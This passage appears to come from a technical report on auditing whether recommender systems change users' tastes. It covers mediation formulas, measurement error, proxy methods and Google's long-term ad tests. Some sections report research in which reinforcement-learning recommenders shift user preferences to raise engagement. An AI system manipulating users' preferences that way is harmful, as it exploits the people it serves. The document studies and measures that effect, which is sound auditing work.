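In 2014, VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed effects that the data can identify in spite of a recanting witness. Instead of giving each user the taste that they personally would have had under the old ranking, the analyst imagines giving them a taste drawn at random from those that similar users would have had. Let G(a) be a random draw from the distribution of M(a) among users with the same characteristics before the test. The *interventional* effects are:

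- Interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]
- Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

Leaving out characteristics measured before the test, the average that combines the new ranking with old tastes is

E[Y(1, G(0))] = Σₘ Σₗ E[Y | A = 1, L = l, M = m] P(L = l | A = 1) P(M = m | A = 0).

The formula estimates the value of a taste by comparing users with the same click status, which avoids the error of ignoring the click. But it takes the share of each taste from all users of the old ranking together, whether or not they clicked, so it keeps the changes in taste that came through the click. The ranking must be as good as random, and the taste must be as good as random among users with the same ranking, click status and earlier characteristics. The analyst doesn't need to know who would click under both rankings.

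In the example, 80% of users click under the new ranking, and a random draw from the tastes under the old ranking gives 20% of them the taste. Average viewing is therefore 29 + 2 + 3 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 36.6 minutes. It would be 41.4 minutes if the draw came from the tastes under the new ranking, and 30.4 minutes if users had the old ranking and tastes drawn from it. The interventional indirect effect is 41.4 − 36.6 = 4.8 minutes, and the interventional direct effect is 36.6 − 30.4 = 6.2 minutes.

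*Mediation Analysis with Time-Varying Exposures and Mediators* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) extended the approach to policies and mediators that change over time. Its *mediational g-formula* reduces to a version of the mediation formula when earlier policies and mediators do not affect the confounders.

In 2017, Zheng and van der Laan proposed drawing the mediator from its distribution among people with the same history, including what has happened since the policy began. Their direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but they measure something narrower. In the example, users who clicked have the same 60% chance of having the taste under either ranking, so the indirect effect is zero and all 11 minutes count as direct. Tastes that users acquired by clicking on what the new ranking offered do not count as changes in taste. The method would therefore be a poor choice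 for an auditor who wants to know whether the system changed its users.

#### When the parts do not add up

With the draws VanderWeele and colleagues use, the direct and indirect effects add up to E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]. This sum may differ from the total effect because drawing tastes at random breaks the link between a user's taste and everything else about them. In the example, most users with the taste under the new ranking have clicked, so they get recommendations that suit it. After a random draw, more of the users with the taste get recommendations that don't suit it, and average viewing falls from 43 minutes to 41.4.

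The same thing happens under the old ranking, where viewing falls from 32 to 30.4 minutes. The two losses are equal, so the effects happen to add up to 11. If the taste added only 10 minutes of viewing for users who clicked under the old ranking, the total effect would be 12.2 minutes and the interventional effects would add up to 11.4.

Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, derive a formula for the gap between the two kinds of indirect effect. For a randomised policy and a mediator that is either present or absent,

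natural indirect effect − interventional indirect effect = Cov(M(1) − M(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)).

The covariance is positive when the people whose tastes the new ranking changes are also those whose viewing the taste increases most. In the example, it is 1.2 minutes if everyone who clicks under the old ranking also clicks under the new one, and 3.2 minutes if nobody clicks under both. The covariance is probably often positive in recommenders, because the clicks that help to form a taste also train the system to serve it. Interventional effects would then understate how much engagement came from changing users' tastes.

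Yu and colleagues also show in simulations that an interventional effect and its natural counterpart can have opposite signs. They propose testing for such differences by comparing the total effect with the sum of the interventional effects. If the total and the sum differ, at least one interventional effect must differ from its natural counterpart.

Yu and colleagues applied this test to a trial that randomly offered housing vouchers to families in poor neighbourhoods. The mediators were later neighbourhood poverty and the number of times a family moved, and the outcome was a mental health score. The estimated total effect was 0.084, but the interventional effects added up to only 0.002. They call these estimates purely illustrative, and their printed confidence interval for the difference does not contain their estimate of it. The test can also miss large differences. In the video app example,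 the interventional effects add up exactly to the total effect, yet the indirect effect is 4.8 minutes by one definition and 6 to 8 minutes by the other.

### Miles's objection

The statistician Caleb Miles raised a more basic objection in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*. He argues that a measure of mediation should be zero if the policy does not affect anyone's outcome by changing their mediator. Natural indirect effects meet this standard, which he calls the *sharp null criterion*, but interventional indirect effects do not.

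Suppose half of the app's users watch only on their commute, which always takes 30 minutes. The new ranking gives all of them a taste for short clips, but this doesn't change how long they watch. The ranking doesn't affect the tastes of the other half, but those who like short clips watch longer than those who don't.

| | Commuters (50%) | Other users (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong taste under the old ranking | 0% | 50% |
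| Strong taste under the new ranking | 100% | 50%, the same people |
| Minutes without the taste | 30 | 30 |
| Minutes with the taste | 30 | 50 |

The new ranking raises the overall share of users with the taste from 25% to 75%, but nobody watches longer because the ranking changed their taste. If the company did not know before the test who was a commuter, the random draws would come from all users together. They would raise the share with the taste from 25% to 75% among the other users too, adding 10 minutes to their viewing. Averaged over all users, the interventional indirect effect is therefore 5 minutes. This is not an estimation error, since the company would get the same answer if it knew exactly how the taste affected each person's viewing. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, Miles shows that the interventional indirect effect can come arbitrarily close to 25 percentage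 points, positive or negative, even when no individual's effect is mediated.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such a case and considered it extremely unusual, because it requires that there be no overlap between the people whose mediator the policy changes and the people for whom the mediator matters. They seem right about most platforms, where some users will surely belong to both groups. Miles replies that analysts who rely on this overlap should state it as an assumption. Even under that assumption, a non-zero interventional effect shows only that mediation exists for someone, and its sign can be wrong even when everyone's mediated effect has the same sign.

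Another defence is that researchers use interventional effects to answer a different question. Nguyen and colleagues explain that researchers define natural effects for individuals and then average them, but define interventional effects for groups of people with the same earlier characteristics. Miles accepts that an interventional effect can usefully describe what would happen if someone changed the distribution of a mediator. In health disparities research, for instance, it can show how much a gap would shrink if a disadvantaged group had the same distribution of some risk factor as an advantaged one.

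This defence is less useful to an auditor, who wants to explain a gain that came from changes in particular people. The usual terminology is also confusing. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (2023) collects passages in which methodologists describe interventional effects as "analogues" of natural ones. Yu and colleagues cite a review of 16 applied studies, none of which clearly distinguished the two kinds of effect when interpreting its results.

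### Newer effects and hidden witnesses

Some researchers have accepted the objection and looked for effects that meet Miles's standard. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) proposed one solution. Iván Díaz later proposed another, which draws a random value for the witness instead of the mediator. On the app, a user's recommendations would respond to her own click, while her taste would respond to the click of a randomly chosen similar user, her *recanting twin*.

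Comparisons of this kind give an effect for each of the four paths from ranking to viewing, and each effect is zero if nobody's viewing changes along that path. A fifth term makes the parts add up to the total. According to *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024), this term measures the extent of confounding by the witness.

Recanting-twin effects detect a path more reliably, but they may not measure its importance well. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with natural effects in 320 simulated settings, chosen so that a path could raise the outcome for some people and lower it for others. Across four scenarios, the two kinds of effect differed in sign 5% to 43% of the time and in which path was larger 15% to 56% of the time. The results depended strongly on how a person's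 value of the witness under one policy was related to their value under the other, a relationship that no experiment reveals.

Le and colleagues also show that the effects agree exactly in linear models where the witness does not change the mediator's value, as in the first version of the click example. Both conditions for disagreement are plausible on a platform. Clicks help the system serve a taste, and the same taste may lead some people to watch more and others to tire of the app.

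Early behaviour may also be hidden from the company. A user who sees a short clip in the app may then watch similar clips elsewhere, which could change both her tastes and the time she has left. Wu and colleagues show how to estimate one path-specific effect in this situation, using two recorded *proxies* for the hidden witness. Roughly, any connection between either proxy and the mediator must run through the witness, and the proxies must carry enough information to stand in for it, among other conditions. If all the variables have a limited number of values, each proxy needs at least as many values as the witness.

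The method recovers only the part of the policy's effect on the mediator that does not pass through the witness, so it leaves out any taste users acquired from what they watched elsewhere. It still requires cross-world independence, so it solves the missing-data problem but not the problem of splitting the witness's two roles.

### Immediate and delayed effects in reinforcement learning

An eight-week test contains hundreds of recommendations for each user, and the analyst may want to know when they affect engagement as well as how. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits the effect of a policy into immediate and delayed parts, and each of those into direct and mediated parts. In its model, a system observes the person's current *state* at each step and takes an action. The action affects a mediator, and the state, action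 and mediator together determine the reward and the next state.

For a recommender, the action is today's recommendation and the reward is today's engagement. The four effects are:

| Effect | Path to today's engagement |
|---|---|
| Immediate direct | Today's recommendation → today's engagement |
| Immediate mediated | Today's recommendation → today's mediator → today's engagement |
| Delayed direct | Earlier recommendations → today's state → today's engagement |
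| Delayed mediated | Earlier recommendations → earlier mediators → today's state → today's engagement |

To calculate them, the analyst estimates today's average engagement in five situations:

1. The new policy runs throughout.
2. The new policy runs until yesterday. Today the old policy chooses the recommendation, but the mediator comes from the distribution that the new policy would produce.
3. The new policy runs until yesterday and the old policy runs today.
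4. The old policy chooses every recommendation, but until yesterday the mediators come from the distribution that the new policy would produce.
5. The old policy runs throughout.

The differences between successive situations are the immediate direct, immediate mediated, delayed direct and delayed mediated effects, in that order. These effects add up to the total effect, and Ge and colleagues average each one over time. They follow Zheng and van der Laan in treating the mediators as random draws given the current state. Earlier estimators of this kind became exponentially less precise as the number of steps grew. Ge and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the current state contains all the relevant information from the past.

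They applied the method to a trial that sent phone notifications to first-year medical interns. Some notifications suggested taking a break, while others summarised an intern's recent sleep or activity. Researchers randomised the notifications and recorded each intern's activity, sleep and mood. Both delayed effects on mood were statistically significant and made up most of the total effect, while neither immediate effect was significant. An analysis that related each notification only to the mood right after it would have missed most of the notifications' effect. If recommenders work similarly, a company that studies one session at a time could miss most of the preference path. But notifications to stressed doctors differ greatly from video recommendations, so the trial is only weak evidence about platforms.

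#### Whether a taste is a state or a mediator

The four effects depend on how the analyst classifies taste. In the original short-clips example, which had no early click, viewing was 32 minutes with the old ranking and old tastes, 35 with the old ranking and new tastes, and 43 with the new ranking and new tastes. Suppose one session forms the taste and the next session's viewing is the outcome. The analyst could treat the taste as part of the user's starting state in the next session, or as a mediator that the earlier session produced and the state carries forward. The analyst could also treat the whole test as a single step, with taste as the mediator.

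| How the analyst classifies taste | Immediate direct | Immediate mediated | Delayed direct | Delayed mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the start of a session | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mediator from the session before | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mediator within one long step | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The users behave identically in all three rows. A company that classified taste as a state could truthfully report that none of its gain was mediated, although 3 of the 11 minutes came from changed tastes even by this method. The method also counts the 3 minutes of interaction as immediate and direct. To get the 6-minute figure, an auditor would have to change the policy and the tastes in the opposite order.

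Published methods also classify effects differently. *Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis under a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies the same interns with several mediators at once, including sleep, activity and heart rate variability. Its model has no separate state. Past notifications instead affect later mood through earlier mediators and moods, which carry the effects that Ge and colleagues would trace through the state. The model is linear, which makes the effects of related mediators easier to calculate but leaves out interactions like the one between clicks and tastes.

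Classifying everything that carries over as "state" is especially risky for a recommender, because the state would include both the system's information about a user and the user's current preferences. The delayed direct effect would then combine the system's learning with changes in the user's preferences. The analyst could divide the state into those two parts, but an earlier click affects both, so the click would again be a recanting witness.

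## Measuring preferences that cannot be observed

The examples so far treated each user's taste as known. A real company records what people watch, not what they like, so it needs a proxy for taste. It also has to decide which part of a user's disposition to measure, because that choice affects how much engagement is attributed to preference change and how much is counted as direct.

### Taste, belief, habit or knowledge

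Suppose the new ranking adds 11 minutes a day in five ways. Better matches add 2 minutes. Users come to enjoy short clips more, which adds 3. They come to believe that keeping up with online arguments is important, which adds 1. They get into the habit of opening the app whenever they wait for a bus, which adds 3. They learn that the app has good woodworking videos, which adds 2.

| What counts as the mediator | Indirect effect (minutes) | Direct effect (minutes) |
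|---|---|---|
| Taste | 3 | 8 |
| Taste and belief | 4 | 7 |
| Taste, belief and habit | 7 | 4 |
| Taste, belief, habit and knowledge of the app | 9 | 2 |

All four rows are correct. An auditor worried about compulsive use would want to include habit, while one worried about changes in what people want could leave it out. Knowledge of what the app offers is the hardest to classify. It is a belief that users carry into the next session, but someone who learns that a library stocks crime novels hasn't changed in a way most people would object to. It seems best to leave such knowledge out of the mediator and to report that it was left out.

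The arithmetic is this simple only because the five contributions do not affect one another. In practice, someone who opens the app at every bus stop has more chances to acquire a taste for short clips. Habit then influences both taste and viewing, which makes it a recanting witness for the effect through taste. VanderWeele (2016) notes that an analyst can still estimate the joint effect through a mediator and its predecessors, here taste and habit. He also warns against estimating the proportion mediated by each mediator separately and adding up the results, because this method fails if the mediators affect one another or interact.

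### Surveys, randomised menus and logs

The most direct way to measure a taste is to ask people about it, as the chatbot trial did with the wish for AI companionship. A major advantage is that the answers come from outside the engagement data. But *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* points out that mediation analysis assumes the mediator is measured without error, while surveys measure attitudes and beliefs imprecisely. On a platform, most users will ignore the survey, and those who answer are probably unusually keen users. The policy may also change how people answer. After four weeks with a warm chatbot, someone may just find it easier to admit to wanting a chatbot's company.

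The company could instead occasionally show users of both rankings a menu of videos drawn at random from the same list, and record what they pick. Neither ranking influences these menus, so any systematic difference between the groups' choices must come from the users. That difference could still reflect knowledge rather than taste, for instance if users of the new ranking recognise a comedian's name. A single choice also reveals little about one person, and random menus are dull, so the company can't show many of them. The method is therefore better for measuring how far average tastes moved than for measuring each person's taste, which the mediation formula also requires.

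Many recommenders already choose partly at random. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that, for each item shown, platforms also log an item the algorithm could have shown instead, along with the relative probability of the two. An analyst can then estimate the average effect of showing content with more of some feature, even if hidden preferences influence both users' behaviour and the pair of items they might have seen. This estimate includes the effects of whatever else accompanies the feature in that algorithm's output. If the new ranking picks funnier short clips than the old one did, its users will respond more strongly to short clips even if the two groups have the same tastes. Comparing the groups' tastes therefore still requires identical menus.

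Inferring tastes from ordinary logs is the cheapest method and covers every user. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* does this for two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. Its model condenses each person's viewing history into a current preference state and gives recommended titles a bonus. The model predicted how viewing would shift between titles when one became more or less prominent, and its predictions correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment. This is good evidence that the model predicts choices, but it does not show whether earlier viewing changed people's tastes or only revealed them. The study focuses on how preferences evolve and does not separate these explanations.

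Behaviour can also differ from what a person wants. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who opens a music app at work to hear calm music. The app plays one track after another until the listener intervenes, so a long run would look like a strong preference in a log, even though its length may have little to do with how well the music suits the work.

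### Why taste inferred from engagement makes the analysis circular

If an analyst uses minutes watched in the eighth week to measure both engagement and taste, users with equal measured taste will have equal engagement under either ranking. A regression will then give taste a coefficient of 1 and the ranking a coefficient of 0, so the whole 11-minute gain will appear to come from changed tastes, regardless of its actual cause.

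No careful analyst would do this, but less obvious versions have the same problem. A common measure of taste is the share of a person's clicks that goes to each kind of content. If the new ranking raises the proportion of short clips in the feed from 30% to 60%, and users click on everything at the same rate as before, the share of their clicks that goes to short clips will also double, even though their tastes have not changed.

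The analyst can correct for this by comparing what people clicked on with what the app showed them. But suppose short clips make up half of the feed under both rankings, and their share of clicks rises from one-half to two-thirds. Users may have acquired a taste for short clips, or the new ranking may choose better ones. Both explanations fit the log, so how the analyst divides the extra clicks between them depends on an assumption. For example, an analyst who assumes that the quality of the clips stayed the same will attribute the extra clicks to taste.

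Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a short-video platform that boosted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. They argue that the recommender had been undersupplying celebrity content and that the campaign revealed existing demand for it. If they are right, the gain lasted because the recommender had learned more about its users. But a taste score based on clicks would also have risen, and an analyst using that score in a mediation analysis could have attributed much of the gain to changed preferences.

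The company can reduce the circularity by measuring taste with surveys or randomised menus and leaving those sessions out of the engagement total. Using clicks from an earlier week helps less, because the recommender also adjusts the later feed to those clicks.

### How random error shrinks the preference path

Even an independent measure of taste will contain errors. Suppose the company observes M* = M + error, where M is true taste and the error is random and unrelated to the ranking, true taste or viewing. The measure's *reliability*, κ (kappa), is the share of its variation among users with the same ranking that comes from true differences in taste.

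Take a linear model in which the ranking raises the average taste score by b and each point of taste adds g minutes under either ranking. The true indirect effect is bg. The error affects the estimates as follows:

1. Random errors average out within each test group, so the estimate of b is still correct.
2. Some of the differences in M* between users of the same ranking are noise, which has no effect on viewing. A regression therefore estimates the value of a point of taste as κg instead of g.
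3. The estimated indirect effect is κbg.
4. The total effect doesn't depend on the measure of taste, so the estimated direct effect rises by the amount the indirect effect has lost.

If the true indirect and direct effects are 6 and 5 minutes and the reliability is 0.5, the analyst will report 3 and 8. The share of the gain attributed to changed tastes falls from 55% to 27%. (The short-clips example also gave 3 and 8 for one order of changes, but an interaction caused that result, and this model has no interaction.) A noisier survey makes the preference path look smaller, which favours a company that wants to show it hasn't changed its users.

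Adjusting for other characteristics can make this bias worse. Suppose true taste and error each account for half of the variation in the score, and past viewing predicts half of the variation in true taste but none of the error. After the analyst adjusts for past viewing, only a third of the remaining variation comes from true taste, and the estimated indirect effect falls to 2 minutes. The analyst may still need the adjustment to deal with confounding.

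A yes-or-no measure has similar problems. In the short-clips example, suppose a questionnaire classifies 90% of users correctly, regardless of their taste or which ranking they see. The measured share of users with the strong taste then rises from 26% to 50%, while the true share rises from 20% to 50%. Under the new ranking, users classified as having the taste average 51 minutes and the others 35, so the taste appears to add 16 minutes instead of 20. The estimated indirect effect is 16 × 0.24 = 3.84 minutes, more than a third below the true effect of 6 minutes.

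According to VanderWeele, random error always biases the indirect effect towards zero if there is no interaction between policy and mediator and either the mediator is binary or both mediator and outcome are continuous. In other cases it often does, but not always. Errors that depend on the ranking can make an indirect effect appear when there is none. If the new ranking made users 10 percentage points more likely to report a strong taste without changing anyone's taste, and reporting a strong taste predicted 16 extra minutes, the analyst would find an indirect effect of 1.6 minutes.

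### Corrections for error and what they require

When the linear model holds, the analyst only needs to divide the estimated indirect effect by the reliability and subtract the result from the total. The corrected indirect effect is 3/0.5 = 6 minutes, which leaves a direct effect of 11 − 6 = 5 minutes. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2020) uses this method but calls it tentative in its own, more complicated setting.

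The reliability is hard to estimate. If it were really 0.4, the indirect effect would be 7.5 minutes. An estimate from both test groups together will be too high, because it counts the difference in taste that the ranking caused as true variation. The company could survey the same people twice and compare their answers, but a bad mood that lasts through both surveys would make the answers look more reliable than they are.

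Other methods can be used without knowing the reliability. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Lin (2012), in *Robust Estimation of Pure/Natural Direct Effects with Mediator Measurement Error*, developed a three-stage method that needs neither repeated measurements nor a validation sample (people whose true values the researchers know). *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) offers an estimator that tolerates both random error in the mediator and hidden confounding between mediator and outcome, but it assumes that certain effects add together without interacting. That is a strong assumption for a recommender, which may make a taste more valuable by serving it better.

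#### Combining two imperfect measures

Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, show that two proxies, like those for a hidden witness, can identify the natural effects when nobody observes the mediator. In the short-clips example, the proxies could be the questionnaire and one choice from a random menu. Suppose 70% of people with the strong taste pick a short clip from the menu, compared with 30% of people without it. The company doesn't know these percentages or the questionnaire's error rate. It sees only the following figures for users of the new ranking:

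| Choice from the menu | Report a strong taste | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Short clip | 66% | 47 |
| Something else | 34% | 39 |

The analyst solves for the number of minutes to assign to each questionnaire answer so that the averages in both rows are correct. The solution is 55.5 minutes for people who report the taste and 30.5 for people who don't. Among users of the old ranking, 26% report the taste, and 0.26 × 55.5 + 0.74 × 30.5 = 37 minutes. This is the correct average for the new ranking with the old tastes, even though both measures contain errors.

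The method still needs the usual assumptions about confounding, including cross-world independence, and it adds three conditions:

- Among users with the same ranking and taste, the menu choice must be unrelated to viewing time. This fails if a free evening makes people both pick a short clip and watch for longer.
- Among users with the same taste, the questionnaire answer must be unrelated to the ranking and to the menu choice. A score based on clicks can't replace the questionnaire, because the ranking influences clicks directly.
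- The proxies must vary enough with taste. If people with and without the taste chose alike from the menu, the two rows of the table would be identical and the equations would have no unique solution.

If the last condition is in doubt, *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) offers an approach that can still give a range for the effects. *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (2026) shows that three proxies can be enough to estimate how far the policy moved a hidden taste, again under strong conditions. That estimate would not show how much engagement the change produced.

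A platform has thousands of noisy measurements of each user and could use them all to measure preferences. Yadav, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *Causal Mediation Analysis with High-Dimensional Surrogates*, using DNA measurements as proxies for a biological process that is hard to observe. They show that a fixed number of noisy measurements generally doesn't identify the effects without strong restrictions, such as those on the two proxies above. The remaining error vanishes as the number of measurements grows, provided that a few hidden factors drive all of them. But their model also assumes that the treatment affects the measurements only through these factors. Clicks violate this assumption because the ranking affects them directly by determining what users see, and this may be the strongest common factor in a click log.

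### Inferring changing preferences in a simulation

Carroll and colleagues (2022) also used their simulation, described earlier, to test whether they could infer changing preferences from choices alone. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. An item is worth 1 to the user if the two directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At every step, the recommender offers a mix of items called a *slate*, and the user chooses one. The method assumes that the researchers know how people choose:

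P(choose x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β × value of x to the user)

A higher β means that the user chooses what she likes more consistently. After each choice, users drift towards preferences that they expect future slates to satisfy. The method doesn't know the rules of this drift and has to learn them:

1. A neural network reads the slates and choices so far and estimates the probability of each possible preference at the next step.
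2. The choice formula combines these probabilities with the next slate to predict the next choice.
3. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices that users actually made. The network never sees a preference.
4. To forecast the effects of a new policy, the researchers let the policy propose a slate, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat.

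The researchers simulated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training. The trajectories came from a mixture of policies with a lot of random variation, so the network was trained on users' responses to many kinds of slate. Other networks estimated a user's initial preference from later behaviour, then predicted the preferences the same user would have had under another policy.

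Besides valuing users' choices by their induced and initial preferences, Carroll and colleagues valued them by "natural" preferences, meaning those that users would have developed if the recommender had shown content at random. The following results use the simulation's true rules instead of the network's estimates:

| Policy | Induced preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Induced minus natural |
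|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Short-sighted (myopic) | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The penalised system also earned reward for items that scored well by initial and natural preferences. It got 30% less engagement than ordinary reinforcement learning, but its users chose items that they would have valued highly without its influence.

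#### Why the distance measure is not an indirect effect

The last column is the researchers' measure of distance between induced and natural preferences. Like a natural indirect effect, it keeps the policy the same and changes only the preferences, but it changes them after the user has already chosen.

Suppose a slate contains a short clip and a woodworking video. With her natural tastes, a user would value the woodworking video at 1 and the clip at 0. The policy has reversed these tastes, so she picks the clip, which is worth 1 to her now and 0 by her natural tastes. The distance is therefore 1. But with her natural tastes, she would have picked the woodworking video from the same slate and also valued it at 1. Her engagement did not depend on the change in taste, so the natural indirect effect is zero.

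To calculate a natural indirect effect, the researchers would have to let users with natural preferences make their own choices under the new policy. The recommender would then respond to those choices with different slates, which would bring back the recanting witness problem. Since people tend to choose what they like, the 8.58 points probably overstate how much engagement depended on changed preferences. The distance is better suited to Carroll and colleagues' purpose of flagging policies whose users end up choosing things they would otherwise have liked little.

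#### How well the method worked

When the researchers tested the network on held-out data, it predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that knew the true rules. It was much less accurate about the size of the shifts that reinforcement learning caused. For the policy in the top row of the table, it estimated an induced value of 5.58 and a natural value of 2.05, a gap of 3.53, which is less than half the true gap. For the penalised policy, it estimated a gap of 1.54, while the true gap was 0.71. The network still ranked the two policies correctly by how much they shifted preferences, so a company could use such estimates to compare policies, but they would be a poor measure of how much a policy had changed its users.

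Preferences would be harder to estimate for real users. The researchers had to assume a choice formula because inferring hidden preferences without one seemed too difficult, and they acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can predict the same choices. A somewhat wrong formula did little harm in their tests, and larger mistakes tended to make predictions of choices worse, but checking those predictions would not catch every mistake. If a new ranking selected better clips within a category, a formula that ignored quality could still predict choices well while overestimating users' taste for that category. The simulated users also had to choose something from every slate, so they could never close the app, and whether users stay or leave is a large part of what engagement measures on a real platform.

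### Estimating preference effects from real logs

In *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference*, Cai, Feng and colleagues studied how recommending one item changes the chance that a user will later like another. They used Microsoft News records covering 750,434 users and almost 98 million recommendations, and counted a click as a like. To make the comparison fairer, they compared users within short periods. They also matched users who had already seen the first article with users who hadn't but had similar click rates, both overall and for that article's category.

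For pairs of articles with overlapping readerships, seeing the first raised the chance of clicking on the second by an average of 0.75 percentage points, a noticeable effect given that users clicked on only about 4% of all recommendations. The increase was 1.24 points when the two articles belonged to the same category and 0.24 points when they didn't. Cai and colleagues conclude that the service's recommendations unavoidably lead to filter bubbles, in which a system keeps reinforcing the interests people already have. They suggest recommending articles that suit a user's tastes but come from categories the user has clicked on less.

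The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. After matching, overall click rates still differed significantly between the two groups in 19% of comparisons, down from 51% before matching but well above the 5% expected by chance. The method also matches users on only two features, so it can miss other reasons why some of them saw the first article. A reader might click on a second article about the same election because they now know the story, even if their tastes haven't changed. Because the study treats clicks as preferences, it can't separate a changed preference from the engagement that the preference is supposed to explain.

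Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) inferred shifting preferences from three real datasets to improve recommendations. Their model attributes the shifts to outside events, such as a pregnancy or a major news story. They acknowledge that earlier interactions can also change preferences, but they leave this influence out because they consider it weaker and hard to infer from logs, and they report better results without it. The model may be useful for recommending products to someone who has become pregnant, but it cannot measure preference change caused by the recommender, because it assumes there is none. Good predictions of future clicks are therefore little evidence that a model correctly explains why tastes changed.

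## Telling changes in users from changes in the recommender

A company can look for changes in its users without measuring their tastes. It can show the same ranking on the same day to two groups with different histories and compare how much they watch. Any difference must come from a lasting effect of the earlier weeks. The separable-effects experiment described earlier relies on this idea, and Google's search advertising team developed two practical versions of it. But on a service that adapts to each person, the earlier weeks change the recommender as well as the user.

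### Google's post-period and cookie-cookie-day tests

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they measured changes in people's readiness to click on search adverts. A long A/B test alone could not isolate these changes, because the immediate effect of a new advertising rule also varies with the season and with other updates to the system, which can hide a slow change in users. They found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

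In a *post-period* test, the company runs an ordinary A/B test for weeks or months and then gives both groups the old version. Both groups now see the same thing, so any remaining difference in clicks reflects their earlier exposure. The company also compares the groups under the old version before the test, to check that they started out alike. However, it can't tell whether the new version has changed its users until it switches that version off.

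The *cookie-cookie-day* test gives results sooner. A cookie is a small file that identifies a browser, and here it stands in for a user. One group of cookies gets the new version every day. Each day, the company also draws a fresh random group from a large pool that normally gets the old version, and gives this group the new version for that day only. Both groups see the new version that day, but the long-term group has had it for weeks and the one-day group has barely seen it before. By comparing the two groups, the company can follow the change in users as it happens.

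Neither test needs the disposition condition, because random assignment determines both a user's history and the version she sees on the day of the comparison. But the tests give different answers when ranking and taste interact. Suppose only tastes carry over from earlier weeks. In the short-clips example, a post-period test would compare new tastes with old tastes under the old ranking, giving 35 − 32 = 3 minutes, the pure indirect effect. A cookie-cookie-day test would compare them under the new ranking, giving 43 − 37 = 6 minutes, the natural indirect effect, which includes the interaction. A company that used only a post-period test would miss the 3 extra minutes that arise when the new ranking serves tastes it created.

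### How attention to adverts changed

The Google team studied *ads blindness* and *ads sightedness*, in which people become less or more inclined to interact with adverts. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the adverts people had previously seen or clicked on drove both. The team measured quality by the advert's relevance and how good the page it led to was.

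The cookie-cookie-day test tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. Under each change, the average user's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly following

L(t) = α(1 − e^(−βt)),

where L(t) is the learned change after t days, α is its eventual size and β is the speed of learning. The size differed between the ten changes, but a single speed fitted all of them reasonably well. Most of the team's long-term studies ran for about three months.

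Ordinary tests can be too short to capture such slow learning. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants reported that a ranking change on social media can take around a month to have half its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If user learning followed the formula above at that speed, a two-week test would capture 28% of it, an eight-week test 73% and a three-month test 88%.

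A company that already knows how fast users change can extrapolate from a short test. If users have changed by 0.5 minutes after two weeks, and 28% of the eventual change happens in that time, the eventual change would be 0.5/0.28 ≈ 1.8 minutes. Dividing by 0.28 makes any random error 3.6 times as large. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed speed. If users took two months to make half of the eventual change, the same measurement would imply an eventual change of about 3.4 minutes.

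Google acted on its results by halving the number of adverts on its mobile search pages over about two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. They also treat the link between advert quality and learning as a check on the method, since a fault in how long-lived cookies behave would be unlikely to produce such a close link. This is good evidence that the tests detected a real change in people, but weaker evidence that their tastes changed. Someone who has clicked on several useless adverts may ignore the next one because she expects, perhaps correctly, that it will be useless too.

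### Why personalization enters the comparison

The cookie-cookie-day test isolates changes in users only if both groups see the same thing on the day of the comparison. Personalised recommendations usually differ between the groups, because the recommender has learned from the long-term group's behaviour under the new version and from the one-day group's behaviour under the old one.

Let P(0) be what the recommender would have learned about a user under the old version, and P(1) what it would have learned under the new one. Let Y(a, p, m) be the user's engagement when version a is running, the recommender has learned p and the user has disposition m. The total effect then has three parts:

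| Effect | Definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | E[Y(1, P(0), M(0))] − E[Y(0, P(0), M(0))] | The version running today |
| User learning effect | E[Y(1, P(0), M(1))] − E[Y(1, P(0), M(0))] | The user's disposition |
| Personalization effect | E[Y(1, P(1), M(1))] − E[Y(1, P(0), M(1))] | What the recommender has learned |

The middle terms cancel when we add the three effects, as they did for the natural effects. The "direct effect" here is narrower than the natural direct effect, which also includes the recommender's learning.

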